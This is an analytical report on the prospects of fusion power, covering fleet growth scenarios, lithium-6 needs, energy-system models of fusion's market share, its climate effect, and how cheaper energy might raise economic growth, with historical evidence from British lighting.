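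Deuterium fusion would also cause neutron damage. For the same energy, it produces about four-fifths as many neutrons as D-T, although half of them are much slower. Helion hopes to make its helium-3 by fusing deuterium. *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles* leaves open whether it will be easier to solve the engineering problems of D-T or to burn a different fuel. Experiments so far favour D-T, because no machine has come close to the conditions that deuterium alone would require.

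### A path to ten thousand plants

Ward and colleagues sketch how fusion might grow if demonstration plants succeed by 2040. Ten commercial plants, each releasing about 1 GW of heat, would operate in 2050, and the number would rise tenfold each decade to reach 10,000 in 2080.

The researchers equate 10,000 fusion plants with 20% of today's primary energy but do not show the calculation. The plants would release 10 TW of heat, which is half of today's 20 TW of primary energy. At 40% efficiency they would generate 4 TW of electricity, slightly more than the world generates now. That is 20% of 20 TW, so the researchers probably counted the plants' electricity, not their heat. Elsewhere in the paper they assume an efficiency of about 20%, because a fusion plant uses so much of its own electricity. At that efficiency the share would be 10%. If primary energy demand had doubled to 40 TW, every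 share would halve.

| How the output counts | Output | Share of today's 20 TW | Share if demand doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| As heat, the usual method for fission | 10 TW | 50% | 25% |
| As electricity, at 40% efficiency | 4 TW | 20% | 10% |
| As electricity, at 20% efficiency | 2 TW | 10% | 5% |

At the 1.3% growth that the IEA recorded for 2025, demand would double by about 2080, just as the fleet reached 10,000.

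Tenfold growth every decade means doubling every three years. Fission, the nearest precedent, grew this fast only when it was very small. In the figures Dongiovanni and colleagues use, fission output grew fourteenfold between 1965 and 1975, fourfold in the next decade and by about 60% in the decade after that. Solar generation grew about tenfold between 2014 and 2024, but solar panels are mass-produced.

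The last decade would be the hardest, because going from 1,000 plants to 10,000 in ten years means finishing an average of 900 a year. Ward and colleagues estimate that replacing 10,000 plants with a life of 50 years would take only 200 a year, already about twenty times what the fission industry can build now. An industry large enough to finish on time would therefore have to shrink by three-quarters or more once the fleet was complete. If builders stopped expanding at 200 plants a year, which they would reach around 2069, the fleet would not pass 10,000 until about 2115.

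Materials would also slow construction in the early years. The demonstration plants alone would need more than 100 tonnes of lithium-6 by the mid-2030s. Building 200 plants a year would take 20,000 tonnes a year. At Oak Ridge's ratio of mercury to lithium-6, enriching that much would tie up 6 to 20 million tonnes of mercury, or thousands of years of current production, so another enrichment method is essential. Once the fleet stopped growing, the problem would largely disappear, because a plant would burn only about 5 of its 100 tonnes of lithium-6 in 50 years and its successor could use the rest.

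The full fleet would hold a million tonnes of lithium-6, which enrichers would have to extract from at least 15 million tonnes of natural lithium. Ward and colleagues call the fleet's stock a small fraction of the lithium in a billion electric cars, and think the car industry helps fusion by opening mines. However, they assume 50 kg of lithium per car, which is closer to the weight of the lithium carbonate needed to make the battery. The battery contains only about 9 kg of lithium, so enrichers would have to process more lithium than a billion cars contain. The two industries could still share the lithium, since batteries work just as well with the lithium-7 left over from enrichment.

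Dongiovanni and colleagues, who work within the European fusion programme, assume much slower growth. In their fast scenario, fusion's electrical capacity grows as fission's did in its best years and then continues to grow at 12% a year, as if the reactor accidents of the 1970s and 1980s had not slowed fission. It reaches about 1,020 GW in 2100, enough to generate 23% of the electricity the world uses today. In their slow scenario, limited by tritium, it reaches 184 GW.

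## Energy-system models that include fusion

Dongiovanni's team estimated how many fusion plants the industry could build, but not how many customers would buy. Utilities will have other ways to make electricity, some of them cheap, so researchers use energy-system models to estimate how much of the market fusion could win against solar, wind, fission and other sources.

### How the models work

A capacity-expansion model searches for the cheapest set of power stations, batteries and power lines that meets demand in every hour of the year. Leaving out the batteries and lines, it minimises the total, over all technologies, of

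(a × K) + (v × G).

K is the capacity of a technology, a is the yearly cost of owning each kilowatt, G is the yearly output and v is the running cost of each unit of output. Output must equal demand in every hour, no plant can produce more than its size and the weather allow, and emissions must stay below a cap that the researchers set.

The calculation adds plants of each type until one more would earn only what it costs, which limits how much a fusion plant can cost and still be worth building. *The value of fusion energy to a decarbonized United States electric grid* (Schwartz, Ricks and colleagues, 2022) puts the yearly cost of owning a plant at 7.8% of its capital cost. At that rate, a plant whose sales would exceed its running costs by $400 per kW a year is worth building if its capital cost is no more than about $5,100 per kW.

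Other models cover more than the grid. EUROfusion TIMES, the European fusion programme's model, calculates the cheapest energy system for the whole world, including heating and transport. The EPPA model at MIT represents entire economies in 18 regions, with households that buy goods within a budget and prices that adjust until supply matches demand. En-ROADS, a climate simulator, steps forward through time rather than calculating the cheapest system, and includes delays between a new invention, the first plants and large-scale construction.

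### Why firm power gains value

Solar farms in the same region all produce the most power at midday. The first few replace expensive gas, but later ones push the midday price towards zero, and the grid still needs another source at night. Each new farm is therefore worth less than the one before, even if it is cheaper to build.

*The Role of Fusion Energy in a Decarbonized Electricity System* (Armstrong, Field and colleagues, 2024), an MIT Energy Initiative study, treats this loss of value as an extra cost. For wind, the cost is $27 per MWh when wind supplies 25% of electricity and $66 when it supplies 45%. For solar, it is $32 and $97 at the same shares. Adding the $97 to BloombergNEF's $39 for solar electricity in 2025 gives a system cost of about $136 per MWh. A firm plant at $120, roughly Böhnlein's figure for the tenth fusion plant with Lazard's financing, could then be cheaper.

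The hardest gaps to fill come from long spells of bad weather. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Ruhnau and Qvist used 35 years of weather records to design a German grid with only renewables and storage. The worst single shortage lasted two weeks. Because several shortages could follow one another before the stores refilled, the longest period of deficit was nine weeks, and the grid needed three times as much storage as the two-week shortage alone would have required.

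The same effect raises the value of fusion. When the MIT team planned New England's grid for 20 years of weather together, the cheapest mix contained twice as much fusion as the average of 20 plans made for single years. Adding fusion to the options cut the region's projected electricity costs in 2050 by 7%. However, the comparison grid had no firm zero-carbon source at all, so the saving reflects the value of firm power in general, and fission or geothermal plants at the same price might have saved as much.

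Selling backup power would be financially risky. In the MIT model, a New England fusion plant that cost $8,500 per kW would earn almost nothing in 40% of hours and 57% of its yearly income in 1% of hours. It would earn less than it needed in 16 of the 20 simulated years, and ten times what it needed in one. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that power markets would have to pay such plants for being available, or subsidise them, before investors would build enough.

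A plant's running time also depends on its price. At $8,500 per kW, New England's fusion plants run at full power or not at all, filling the gaps left by wind and sun. At $6,000, they run at full power most of the time. At $3,000, the grid has so many that their output follows demand, and they all reach full power together in only 20% of hours. The cost studies, by contrast, assume a capacity factor and calculate a price from it.

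### How large a share fusion could win

The most widely quoted figures for fusion's future share come from the MIT study's global runs. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that fusion plants go on sale in 2035 and that governments hold warming to 1.5°C. In these runs, world electricity use rises from about 25,000 TWh in 2020 to more than 85,000 TWh in 2100. The team ran four cost cases, and the costs below are for American plants in 2021 dollars.

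| Overnight cost in 2050 ($ per kW) | Overnight cost in 2100 ($ per kW) | Fusion's share of world electricity in 2075 | Share in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,800 | 1,500 | 30% | 50% |
| 5,600 | 3,000 | 22% | 38% |
| 8,000 (base case) | 4,300 | 15% | 27% |
| 11,300 | 6,000 | 4% | 10% |

The IAEA's *World Fusion Outlook 2025* gives the same results, but it does not independently support them because the MIT researchers adapted their own report for it, as Witkowski explains in *MITEI fusion study informs International Atomic Energy Agency's "World Fusion Outlook 2025"*. Others have since presented the base case as a projection. The World Economic Forum's *How AI will help get fusion from lab to grid by the 2030s* (2025), for example, reports that fusion will rise from 2 TWh in 2035 to 375 TWh in 2050 and nearly 25,000 TWh in 2100. The MIT team modelled what would happen at a given cost and says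 that it does not predict what fusion will cost.

In the base case, fusion capacity would have to double about every two years from 2035 to reach 375 TWh by 2050, which is faster than fission grew in its best decade. The standard plant in the MIT study supplies 327 MW to the grid, so 25,000 TWh would take about 10,000 such plants. Ward and colleagues imagine the same number for 2080, and the total capacity would be more than three times that in Dongiovanni's fast scenario for 2100. The MIT model slows fusion's early growth somewhat, as happened with fission, but sets no limit for scarce materials such as lithium-6.

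The assumed fall in cost is more plausible, though still optimistic. Going from $11,000 per kW in 2035 to $4,300 in 2100 implies that costs fall by about 7% each time capacity doubles, near the top of the 2% to 8% range that Tang and colleagues expect. At 2%, a plant would still cost about $8,500 per kW in 2100, above the $6,000 at which fusion gets only a tenth of the market.

Fusion's share also differs greatly between regions. The United States and Europe build the first plants, but India generates more fusion power than the United States by 2055 because its demand grows much faster. Africa starts around 2065 and gets about a quarter of its electricity from fusion by 2100. In the most expensive case, China and India build few fusion plants and Africa, where people have the least electricity, builds none, because other technologies cost less in those regions.

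Several of the study's assumptions favour fusion. The model keeps fission almost flat in the United States and Europe, on the grounds that the public and regulators would resist more of it, but sets no such limit on fusion in any country. Armstrong and colleagues admit that fusion's social acceptance is almost untested. The 1.5°C limit also helps fusion, though Raimi and colleagues no longer consider that limit plausible. Whyte, who co-led the study, and Eni, which supported it, have commercial ties to CFS. But the team also published the cases that were unfavourable to fusion.

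### Carbon limits and rival sources

The MIT team also modelled nine regions of the United States in 2050, with fusion at $6,000 per kW and different caps on emissions. American power stations now emit well over 300 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh on average. The last column gives fusion capacity as a share of average demand.

| Region | Local renewables | Role of fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, Southeast | Poor wind, hydro and geothermal | Part of the cheapest mix at every cap from 1 to 50 g per kWh |
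| California, Northeast, Southwest | Strong in one resource, modest onshore wind | None at 50 g; 33% to 55% at 1 g |
| Northwest | Varied, including good hydro | Needed at caps of 1 to 20 g, but never above 26% |
| Central, North Central, Texas | Abundant cheap wind | Only at 4 g or below; 25% to 45% at 1 g |

Fusion is worth building in the windy middle of the country only to remove almost the last 1% of emissions. In the Southeast, it competes even under a loose emissions cap because the region has few other low-carbon options.

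Other firm power sources affect fusion's role as much as the weather does. If New England can build gas plants that capture 95% of their carbon dioxide, fusion must be about $4,000 per kW cheaper before it enters the mix. Hydroelectric dams and geothermal plants limit fusion's role in the Northwest. If engineers learn to drill deep geothermal wells cheaply, geothermal plants could also limit it in places without natural hot springs.

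Fission is fusion's closest rival because it offers the same service. Schwartz and colleagues studied a grid with no carbon emissions covering the eastern United States in the 2040s. They calculated how cheap fusion would have to be for a given amount of it to be worth building. For 100 GW, about as much as America's present fission fleet, it would have to cost between $3,000 and $7,200 per kW.

Roughly half of that range depends on the fusion plant itself. The worst of the three tokamaks the team modelled uses 44% of its electricity to run itself and has running costs of $26 per MWh sold. The best uses 4% and has running costs of $4.40 per MWh. Whether the plasma runs in pulses or almost continuously makes little difference to a plant's value. A tank of hot salt between the reactor and the turbine lets the owner sell more power when prices are high, which raises the plant's value by up to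 $1,000 per kW.

The other half of the range depends on competing technologies, especially the cost of fission. In the two scenarios with affordable fission, a grid without fusion has about 100 GW of fission capacity, and fusion has to displace most of that before it competes with anything else. In the scenario most favourable to fusion, fission is too expensive to build. A policy that made fission cheaper would therefore shrink fusion's market, even though the two industries often ask governments for similar help.

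Small changes in cost have large effects on how much fusion is built. In the middle scenario, a cut of $500 per kW is enough to take fusion from 10 GW to 100 GW. Böhnlein's average for a tenth magnetic plant, about $6,100 per kW, is within Schwartz's range, but the costs implied by Tang's experience rates are above it. At those rates, the eastern grid would have much less than 100 GW of fusion, at least until long after the tenth plant.

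### Arriving late

Fusion's arrival date also matters, because utilities will build other plants before it is available. *Is Fusion Too Late?* (Spitzer, Pelzer and colleagues, 2025) models Europe's energy system from 2030 to 2100, with the continent divided into 39 zones and a year simulated in three-hour steps. The model lets fission expand without limit, and Europe reaches carbon neutrality by 2050 with or without fusion. Plants cost $5,900 per kW in the middle case, $4,000 in the low case and $8,400 in the high case, and get 0.7% cheaper each year.

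If fusion starts in 2035, it supplies about 30% of Europe's electricity in 2100 in the middle case and three-quarters in the low-cost case. In the high-cost case, it makes up less than 1% of capacity. The middle-case plant would cost about $3,700 by 2100, and the MIT model gives fusion a similar share of the world market at similar prices. The two models differ more at high prices, perhaps partly because Spitzer's team let fission compete freely.

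Delaying the start to 2050 has less effect on how much fusion Europe eventually builds, as long as fusion is cheap, but it removes almost all the savings. In the middle case with a 2035 start, fusion saves a total of €253 billion by 2100, or about 3% of yearly system costs. With a 2050 start, Europe saves nothing before 2050, and later savings are discounted more. A euro saved in 2090 is worth about 30 cents in 2030 at a discount rate of 2%, and 5 cents at 5%.

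In this model, adding fusion to Europe's mix makes electricity more expensive to generate but slightly lowers the total cost of a decarbonised energy system, because Europe needs fewer home batteries, hot-water tanks for storing heat and long-distance power lines. Cross-border grid capacity could be 15% to 20% smaller by 2100.

Projections of fusion's share of electricity also depend heavily on how fast researchers assume it can grow. Spitzer and colleagues collected eleven earlier studies, in which fusion's highest share late in the century ranges from 0.1% in one region to 80% worldwide. The 80% comes from a model with no limit on construction. When the same study capped construction at 100 GW a year, about eight times the fission capacity that builders started worldwide in 2025, the share fell to 20%. Another study allowed only 2 GW a year in each region and found a world share of 0.5%.

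### What the chance of fusion is worth

Turnbull, Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *Investigating the value of fusion energy using the Global Change Assessment Model*, treated fusion as an option that could be worth funding even though it may never work, if success would save enough money. They ran a global model of energy and climate with and without fusion and compared the costs. The savings from having fusion were generally far larger than the cost of a full research programme. Their size depended on the climate target, fusion's arrival date and cost, the discount rate, and the availability of fission and carbon capture.

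The MIT study puts the benefit at $3.6 trillion in its base case, discounted at 6%, and $8.7 trillion if plants cost $5,600 per kW in 2050. Even a 5% chance of the base case would be worth $180 billion. But that 5% has to be the chance that the physics works, that governments pursue a very strict climate target for 75 years, and that fission remains restricted.

Spitzer and colleagues reversed this reasoning to estimate what investors believe. If investors spend an amount I on a technology that would save V, the implied probability of success is

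p = I ÷ V.

Spitzer's team estimates that investment relevant to Europe will reach €42 billion by 2035, after adjusting for the returns that investors expect. That is about 17% of the €253 billion saved in the middle case and about 2% of the almost €2 trillion saved in the low-cost case. The share is below 20% in most of the cases with a 2035 start.

These figures are a poor guide to what investors think. Most of the savings would go to electricity customers, not to the companies that developed fusion. If investors expected to keep only half of the savings, the same spending would imply a probability of 33%. Much of the €42 billion is also projected from recent growth in funding. For a 2050 start, the savings are so small that the implied probability approaches 100%, which Spitzer and colleagues read as confidence that fusion will succeed by then. More likely, the method fails when the savings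 are this small. Spitzer is affiliated with Marvel Fusion, a German company developing laser fusion, but the study's conclusion that society may be investing too little doesn't depend on the exact percentage.

### What fusion would do to emissions

The grid studies cannot show how far fusion would cut emissions, because the researchers set the emissions in advance. Under a fixed cap, a new clean source makes the target cheaper to meet but barely changes total emissions. The MIT study can therefore find benefits worth trillions of dollars without finding any extra climate benefit.

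*Assessing the dynamic impact of nuclear fusion on climate change*, a 2026 study using En-ROADS, lets emissions vary. Its results suggest that fusion's climate benefit would be small even if a breakthrough came before 2030, plants were cheap and companies commercialised them quickly. One reason is that construction on a global scale takes decades, a point Climate Interactive's *En-ROADS User Guide* makes about any new energy source. The other is that fusion would replace wind, solar and other clean sources as well as fossil fuels.

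The MIT base case allows a rough check on the first reason. In 2050 its fusion plants generate 375 TWh. If all of that replaced coal power, which emits about a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kWh, it would avoid less than 0.4 billion tonnes a year, or about 1% of today's emissions from energy.

Fusion could do more after 2050 if the world were still burning large amounts of coal and gas, but it would be harder to sell. Without a carbon limit, it would have to beat fossil fuels on cost alone, and neither the cost studies nor these models suggest that it would do so everywhere.

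### Why most of the models cannot test abundance

All these studies estimate which energy sources would meet demand. To learn whether cheap fusion would lead people to use more energy, we also need to know how each model treats demand.

| Study | Area and period | How the model treats demand |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, global runs | World, to 2100 | Responds to prices |
| Armstrong and colleagues, American grids | New England and nine US regions, 2050 | Fixed in advance |
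| Schwartz and colleagues | Eastern United States, 2040s | Fixed, though some use can move by a few hours |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Europe, 2030 to 2100 | Fixed in advance, and constant after 2050 |
| Turnbull and colleagues | World, this century | Responds to prices |
| En-ROADS study | World, this century | Responds to prices |

In the equation at the start of this section, demand is a number that the researchers supply. If the cost of fusion fell to zero, the model would build more fusion plants and fewer of everything else, and the total cost would fall, but demand would stay the same. Schwartz's grid uses an average of 600 GW whether fusion supplies none of it or half. Such a model is well suited to finding which sources meet demand at the lowest cost, but it can't show whether abundant energy would raise energy use, because demand is fixed in advance.

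Ignoring how demand responds to price could cause a large error. Suppose, for illustration, that electricity use rises by about 0.5% for each 1% fall in its price. If fusion halved the price customers pay, they would use about 41% more electricity. If it halved only the cost of generation, and generation made up half the bill, the price would fall by a quarter and use would rise by about 15%. In either case, a grid planned for fixed demand would be too small.

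The EPPA model allows for this kind of response, but the gains it projects are modest. World output between 2035 and 2100 is 0.4% higher with fusion than without it in the base case, and 0.9% higher in the case with $5,600 plants. The gains are small partly because fusion, at $4,300 per kW in 2100, is only somewhat cheaper than other clean sources. They also reflect the model's design, which starts from the world economy of 2014 and includes new uses of energy only where researchers have added them. The MIT team left hydrogen, industrial heat and the removal of carbon dioxide from the air to a later study, and those are among the uses that very cheap fusion would be most likely to expand.

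## What cheaper energy would add to economic growth

In the MIT team's global model runs, fusion raised world output by less than 1%, which seems very little for a source often described as limitless. Whether that estimate is too low depends on how far energy limits output today, which economists usually judge from energy's share of costs.

### Energy's share of costs

A firm keeps buying energy until one more unit adds only as much to its output as the unit costs. If every firm does this and energy takes 8% of national income, 1% more energy adds about 0.08% to output. A 10% fall in the price of energy makes people about 0.8% better off, because they save a tenth of the 8% of income that goes to energy.

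The true share is close to 8%, though it varies by country and year. Americans spent about $1.5 trillion on energy in 2024, or 5.2% of gross domestic product (GDP), according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). In 1981, after two oil crises, they spent 13.3% of GDP. *The evolution and implications of national energy cost shares*, by Agnolucci, De Lipsis and colleagues, found an average of about 9% across 90 countries in 2018. Worldwide, consumers spent $9.9 trillion on energy in 2022, roughly a tenth of world output, according to the IEA's *Strategies for Affordable and Fair Clean Energy Transitions* (2024). Prices were unusually high that year, as they are again in 2026.

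Fusion would lower the cost of electricity, which is only part of this energy. At $100 per MWh, generating the 28,600 TWh of electricity that the world used in 2025 would cost $2.9 trillion, or between 2% and 3% of world output. Halving that cost would make the world a little over 1% richer, so the MIT result is about what we would expect from electricity's share of world output. The gain would grow if cars and furnaces switched to electricity.

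### How the gain depends on substitution

Energy's share of spending alone is a poor guide to the effect of large price cuts, because the share changes as energy gets cheaper. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily people use more energy in place of labour, machinery and other things when its relative price falls. If σ is 0.5, a 10% fall in energy's relative price raises its relative use by about 5%, so its share of spending falls.

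Suppose σ stays constant, energy starts with a share s of spending, and its price falls to a fraction p of today's. Real income is then multiplied by

[(1 − s) + s × p^(1−σ)]^(−1/(1−σ)).

With s = 0.08 and σ = 0.5, halving the price makes the bracket 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.707, or about 0.977. Raising that to the power −2 gives 1.049, a gain of about 5%. If energy is free, the bracket is 0.92 and the gain is 18%, the most that cheaper energy could add with these values. When σ is 1, the formula becomes p^(−s), which rises without limit as the price approaches zero.

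| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if the price halves | Gain if it falls by 90% | Gain if energy is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.4% | 9% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 4.9% | 12% | 18% |
| 0.7 | 5.2% | 15% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 5.5% | 18% | 130% |
| 1 | 5.7% | 20% | No limit |

The gain in output hardly depends on the elasticity σ if the price of energy halves, but depends almost entirely on it if energy becomes nearly free. When σ is below 1, energy's share of spending shrinks as its price falls, so further price cuts eventually save little. At σ = 0.5, a 90% price cut would more than triple energy use, but energy would then account for under 3% of spending.

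These gains are one-off, so an 18% gain spread over 50 years would add about a third of a percentage point to annual growth during those years only. The formula holds the amount of machinery fixed, but richer people would invest more, which in standard growth models eventually makes the gain a third to a half larger.

Agnolucci and colleagues estimated the elasticity, σ, from how much energy's share of GDP rises when energy prices rise. In this kind of model, a 1% price rise increases the share by 1 − σ per cent. Using data for 1980 to 2019, they found that the share rises by about 0.82% within a year of a 1% price rise, which implies σ = 0.18. People whose cars and boilers are already in place have little choice but to pay the higher price. The implied long-run elasticity was 0.31 before 2000 and 0.61 afterwards, an increase they attribute to energy-saving inventions that high prices encouraged.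 They estimate that about half of the adjustment takes some 18 years.

A higher figure comes from Bashmakov, Grubb and colleagues (2024), in *"Minus 1" and energy costs constants*. They find that energy spending in industrialised countries keeps returning to about 7.2% of GDP, give or take 1.5 points, whatever happens to prices. σ = 1 would produce a constant share, and the benefits of cheap energy would then have no ceiling. But the American share has been below their range in several recent years, including 2024, and Sweden's share fell much further over the two centuries for which it has records.

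### Why energy mattered more in 1800

Most textbook growth models, including the standard one by the economist Robert Solow, leave out energy and treat output as depending on labour, machinery and technology. *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth* (Stern and Kander, 2011) adds energy to Solow's model and fits it to Swedish data. It estimates that the elasticity of substitution between energy and the combination of labour and machinery is 0.64 to 0.69.

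In 1800 the energy that Swedes used was worth about 90% as much as the country's GDP. By 2000 the figure was just above 10%. The 1800 figure is high partly because it includes food for workers and fodder for animals. Energy therefore made up about half of all costs in 1800, counting the energy itself as a cost. By the formula above, with σ = 0.65, halving its price would have raised incomes by nearly 40%, compared with 5% at today's share. Free energy would have raised them about sevenfold, compared with 27% today.

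Stern and Kander also simulated Sweden's economic history with some causes of growth removed. With energy use held at its 1800 level, income per person in 2000 would have been 42% of its actual level. Without new technology for using energy, such as better stoves and steam engines, it would have been 24%. But after about 1950, technology that made workers more productive became the main source of growth, and without it income in 2000 would have been 28% of its actual level.

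These reruns exaggerate the effects, since Swedes would have saved, invented and had children differently in a poorer country, as Stern and Kander acknowledge. Their model also implies that technology made labour less productive in the late nineteenth century, which is hard to believe. It is more credible that Swedish growth once depended heavily on getting more energy, and that cheap energy has added less to growth as the country has had more of it. This broad pattern follows from the fall in energy's share and doesn't depend on the exact elasticity.

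### Arguments that energy matters more than its cost

Some researchers think that energy's share of costs badly understates its contribution to output. Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr measured "useful work", the energy that remains after losses in engines, furnaces and lamps. In *Accounting for growth* (2005), they included it as an input alongside labour and machinery and could reproduce American growth from 1900 to the mid-1970s while assuming almost no separate technical progress. The German physicist Reiner Kümmel fitted similar equations to several industrial economies and found that energy's contribution to output was several times its share of costs.

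If they are right, 10% more energy might raise output by 4%, not 0.8%. But a firm that spends 8% of its budget on energy could gain that 4% for 0.8% in extra costs, so it ought to buy more immediately. Kümmel answers that firms cannot, because only machines can use the energy and the machines are already running at capacity. If so, firms are short of machines, and cheaper energy alone would not supply them. The statistical evidence is also weak. Useful work and output both rose steadily for most of the century, so a close fit between them cannot show which caused the other.

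The damage from an energy shortage is a poor measure of the benefit from abundance, although oil shocks seem to support the idea that energy matters more than its cost. Over the past 50 years, downturns in rich countries have been closely associated with high energy spending as a share of income, according to OECD Ecoscope's *Energy expenditures have surged posing challenges for policymakers* (2023). Part of the explanation is that energy is hard to replace in the short run. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.2 and an 8% energy share, doubling the price of energy cuts real income by 7%, whereas halving it adds only 4.4%. Recessions also involve lost jobs and higher interest rates, which a sudden fall in energy prices would not simply reverse.

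The atmospheric scientist Timothy Garrett ties energy use to everything the world has ever produced. Garrett, Grasselli and Keen (2020), in *Past production constrains current energy demands*, treat civilisation as a physical system that needs a constant flow of energy to keep what it has built from decaying. For each year from 1980 to 2017, they compared the world's energy use with its total output from antiquity up to that year. The ratio of energy use to total output stayed close to 5.9 GW per trillion dollars (at 2010 prices).

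On this account, each trillion dollars of output permanently adds 5.9 GW to the world's energy use. World output was about $80 trillion in 2017, so energy use would rise by about 470 GW a year, or 1.3 GW a day. Garrett and colleagues conclude that the world would have to add more than 1 GW of renewable or nuclear power every day to stop emissions rising.

Thirty-eight years of a steady ratio is weak evidence for such a law, because both quantities grow smoothly and the total includes a rough estimate of $250 trillion for everything produced before the year 1. Doubling that estimate lowers the ratio to 5.2. The American economy has grown since 2000 without using more energy, but the United States is only one country and imports many of its goods, so this doesn't refute a claim about the whole world. The equations also contain no price for energy, so they can't show what would happen if it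 became cheaper.

### Uses that do not exist yet

Cost shares reflect how people use energy now. In *Energy Superabundance*, Vernon and Dourado (2022) argue that the largest benefits would come from things nobody does today because they take too much energy. They define superabundance as 40 kW per person, over four times the American level and about twice Iceland's. Supplying that much to everyone alive today would take about 330 TW, sixteen times current use.

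Some of their examples come with the price at which they would become worthwhile:

- **Limestone from seawater.** Making a tonne of limestone this way takes about 2.5 MWh of electricity, while quarrying it takes about 0.01 MWh. It could compete with quarries if power cost around $30 per MWh.
- **Plastics from air and water.** Chemical companies could make the raw materials from carbon dioxide in the air if electricity regularly cost less than $20 per MWh.
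- **Building sand from deserts.** Desert grains are too smooth for concrete, but heating them until they clump would take very roughly 1 MWh a tonne. Doing this for all the sand the world uses would take about a third of its present energy.

It would be hard for fusion to reach these prices, since the lowest price the industry hopes for in its reports, even after long experience, is $60 per MWh. At that price, heating desert sand would cost several times what American builders now pay for ordinary sand.

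Vernon and Dourado's estimate of how demand responds to price also shows how far superabundance is from current forecasts. The estimate, taken from a survey of many studies, is that a 1% price rise cuts energy use by about 0.57% in the long run. Doubling energy use would then require a 70% fall in price, and raising American use from 9.2 kW to 40 kW per person would require a fall of about 92%. American households paid about 17 cents per kWh for electricity in 2025, so their price would have to fall to about 1.3 cents, or $13 per MWh, including the cost of power lines. A smaller price cut would be enough if incomes rose, and Vernon and Dourado warn that the estimate carries many caveats.

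They also point out that markets send energy to its most valuable uses first, so later uses are worth less per unit. That weakens their case for very large gains. They cite a statistical study which found that higher energy use raises growth, but they do not estimate how much income the new uses they describe would add.

Still, the formula with a constant σ cannot rule those gains out. Researchers estimate elasticities from prices that have mostly changed by tens of per cent, or at most by a factor of a few, and nobody has data on an economy where all energy is nearly free. Much of the evidence also comes from periods when prices rose, and people may respond differently when prices fall. A family that insulated its house when gas was expensive will not remove the insulation when gas is cheap. New uses could make σ much higher at very low prices than it is now, and as the table shows, a value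 near 1 would change the answer completely. Models fitted to past prices are therefore reasonable evidence about halving the price but poor evidence about cutting it by 95%.

### What would hold output back next

If energy became very cheap, other costs would make up almost all of the price of goods. Coal is about a sixth of the cost of steel, so Vernon and Dourado don't expect steel prices to fall dramatically even with cheap energy. Steelmakers would still pay for ore, furnaces and workers.

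Cheap energy could make up for some other shortages. Desalination could supply water to new cities in dry places, and faster vehicles would let people live further from work. People in very different societies seem to travel for only about 1.1 hours a day, so faster travel opens up more land without giving people more time. Regulation is another obstacle, and Vernon and Dourado criticise slow approval for power lines, aircraft and a proposed high-speed tunnel between Washington and Baltimore. Governments could remove this obstacle by speeding up permits, but they cannot increase the amount of land in central London.

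Labour is the largest cost in most economies, but AI and robots could change that. In Stern and Kander's model, energy's share of costs falls only while the effective energy supply grows faster than the technology that makes workers more productive. If AI multiplied the work an economy could do and the energy supply did not keep up, energy's share would rise again. *We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy where computers can do all the work that growth depends on. Growth then follows the expansion of computing power, which needs electricity.

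A rough calculation suggests that, for AI, the supply of electricity would be a bigger difficulty than its price. Suppose an AI system that does one person's work runs on a $30,000 chip that lasts four years and draws 1 kW, including cooling. The chip costs 86 cents an hour and the electricity costs 10 cents at $100 per MWh, so halving the price of electricity would cut the total by only about 5%. But a billion such systems would draw 1 TW, nearly a third of the electricity the world uses now. If each did work worth $20 an hour, its owner could afford to pay more than a hundred times today's price for power, and would outbid households and factories until there were enough power plants.

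In that world, the build-rate limit would make energy scarce, and extra supply would be worth far more than energy's cost share today implies. Fusion would probably not help at first, since even the rapid growth that Ward and colleagues sketch would produce only ten commercial plants by 2050. Solar panels already met over a quarter of the growth in world energy demand in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*.

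## What happened where energy became cheap

No whole economy has had nearly free energy, but some uses of energy have become more than 95% cheaper, and some places have gained large supplies of cheap power or fuel within a few years. Economists can treat a price fall as a natural experiment if its cause had nothing to do with demand, because any change in use afterwards is probably a response to the price. None of the cases in this section quite meets that standard, because incomes, populations and laws were also changing.

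### Light in Britain since 1300

Artificial light has one of the longest price records of any use of energy. *Seven centuries of energy services* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2006) traces its price and use in Britain from 1300 to 2000. Between 1800 and 2000, the price fell by a factor of more than 3,000 and income per person rose 15-fold. By 2000, the average person used 6,500 times as much light as in 1800, and the country as a whole used 25,000 times as much.

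Better lamps account for most of the fall in the price of lighting. Over seven centuries, lighting in the United Kingdom became nearly 1,400 times more efficient, while fuel and electricity became only ten times cheaper, according to Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom*. Fusion would make energy cheaper but would not improve lamps, so it could repeat only the smaller of these two changes.

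Britain used more energy for lighting even as lamps improved. Even if the whole 1,400-fold improvement came after 1800, energy use for light must have risen at least 4.6-fold per person and 18-fold in total.

It is harder to say how much of this growth was a response to price, because people were also getting richer. If income had no effect, a 1% fall in price raised the use of light by about 1.1%. If use grew in proportion to income, the increase was about 0.76%, and if it grew faster than income, the increase was smaller still. Two centuries of averages for one country are not enough to show which assumption is right. The early figures are also rough, since Fouquet and Pearson pieced them together from old price records and evidence such as candle taxes.

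In 2014 Roger Fouquet returned to the British data to estimate how demand for heating, passenger transport and lighting responded to income and price over two centuries. Demand for all three became more responsive as the country industrialised, then less responsive as it grew rich. New technologies sometimes interrupted this decline, either because poorer households could now afford the service or because the new version offered richer ones something extra. This suggests that cheap energy would raise use most in countries that are still industrialising, and less in rich countries unless it made something new possible.

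*Solid-State Lighting* (2010), by Jeff Tsao and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, found that people have spent about 0.72% of GDP per person on light for three centuries. The share was much the same in England in 1700, in poor villages without electricity and in rich countries today, according to Sandia's *Cheaper light may encourage more use*.

A constant share would mean that better lamps save no energy. People who always spend the same amount on lighting would, at the same electricity price, buy the same amount of electricity and get more light from it. If the price halved, they would use twice as much electricity for lighting.

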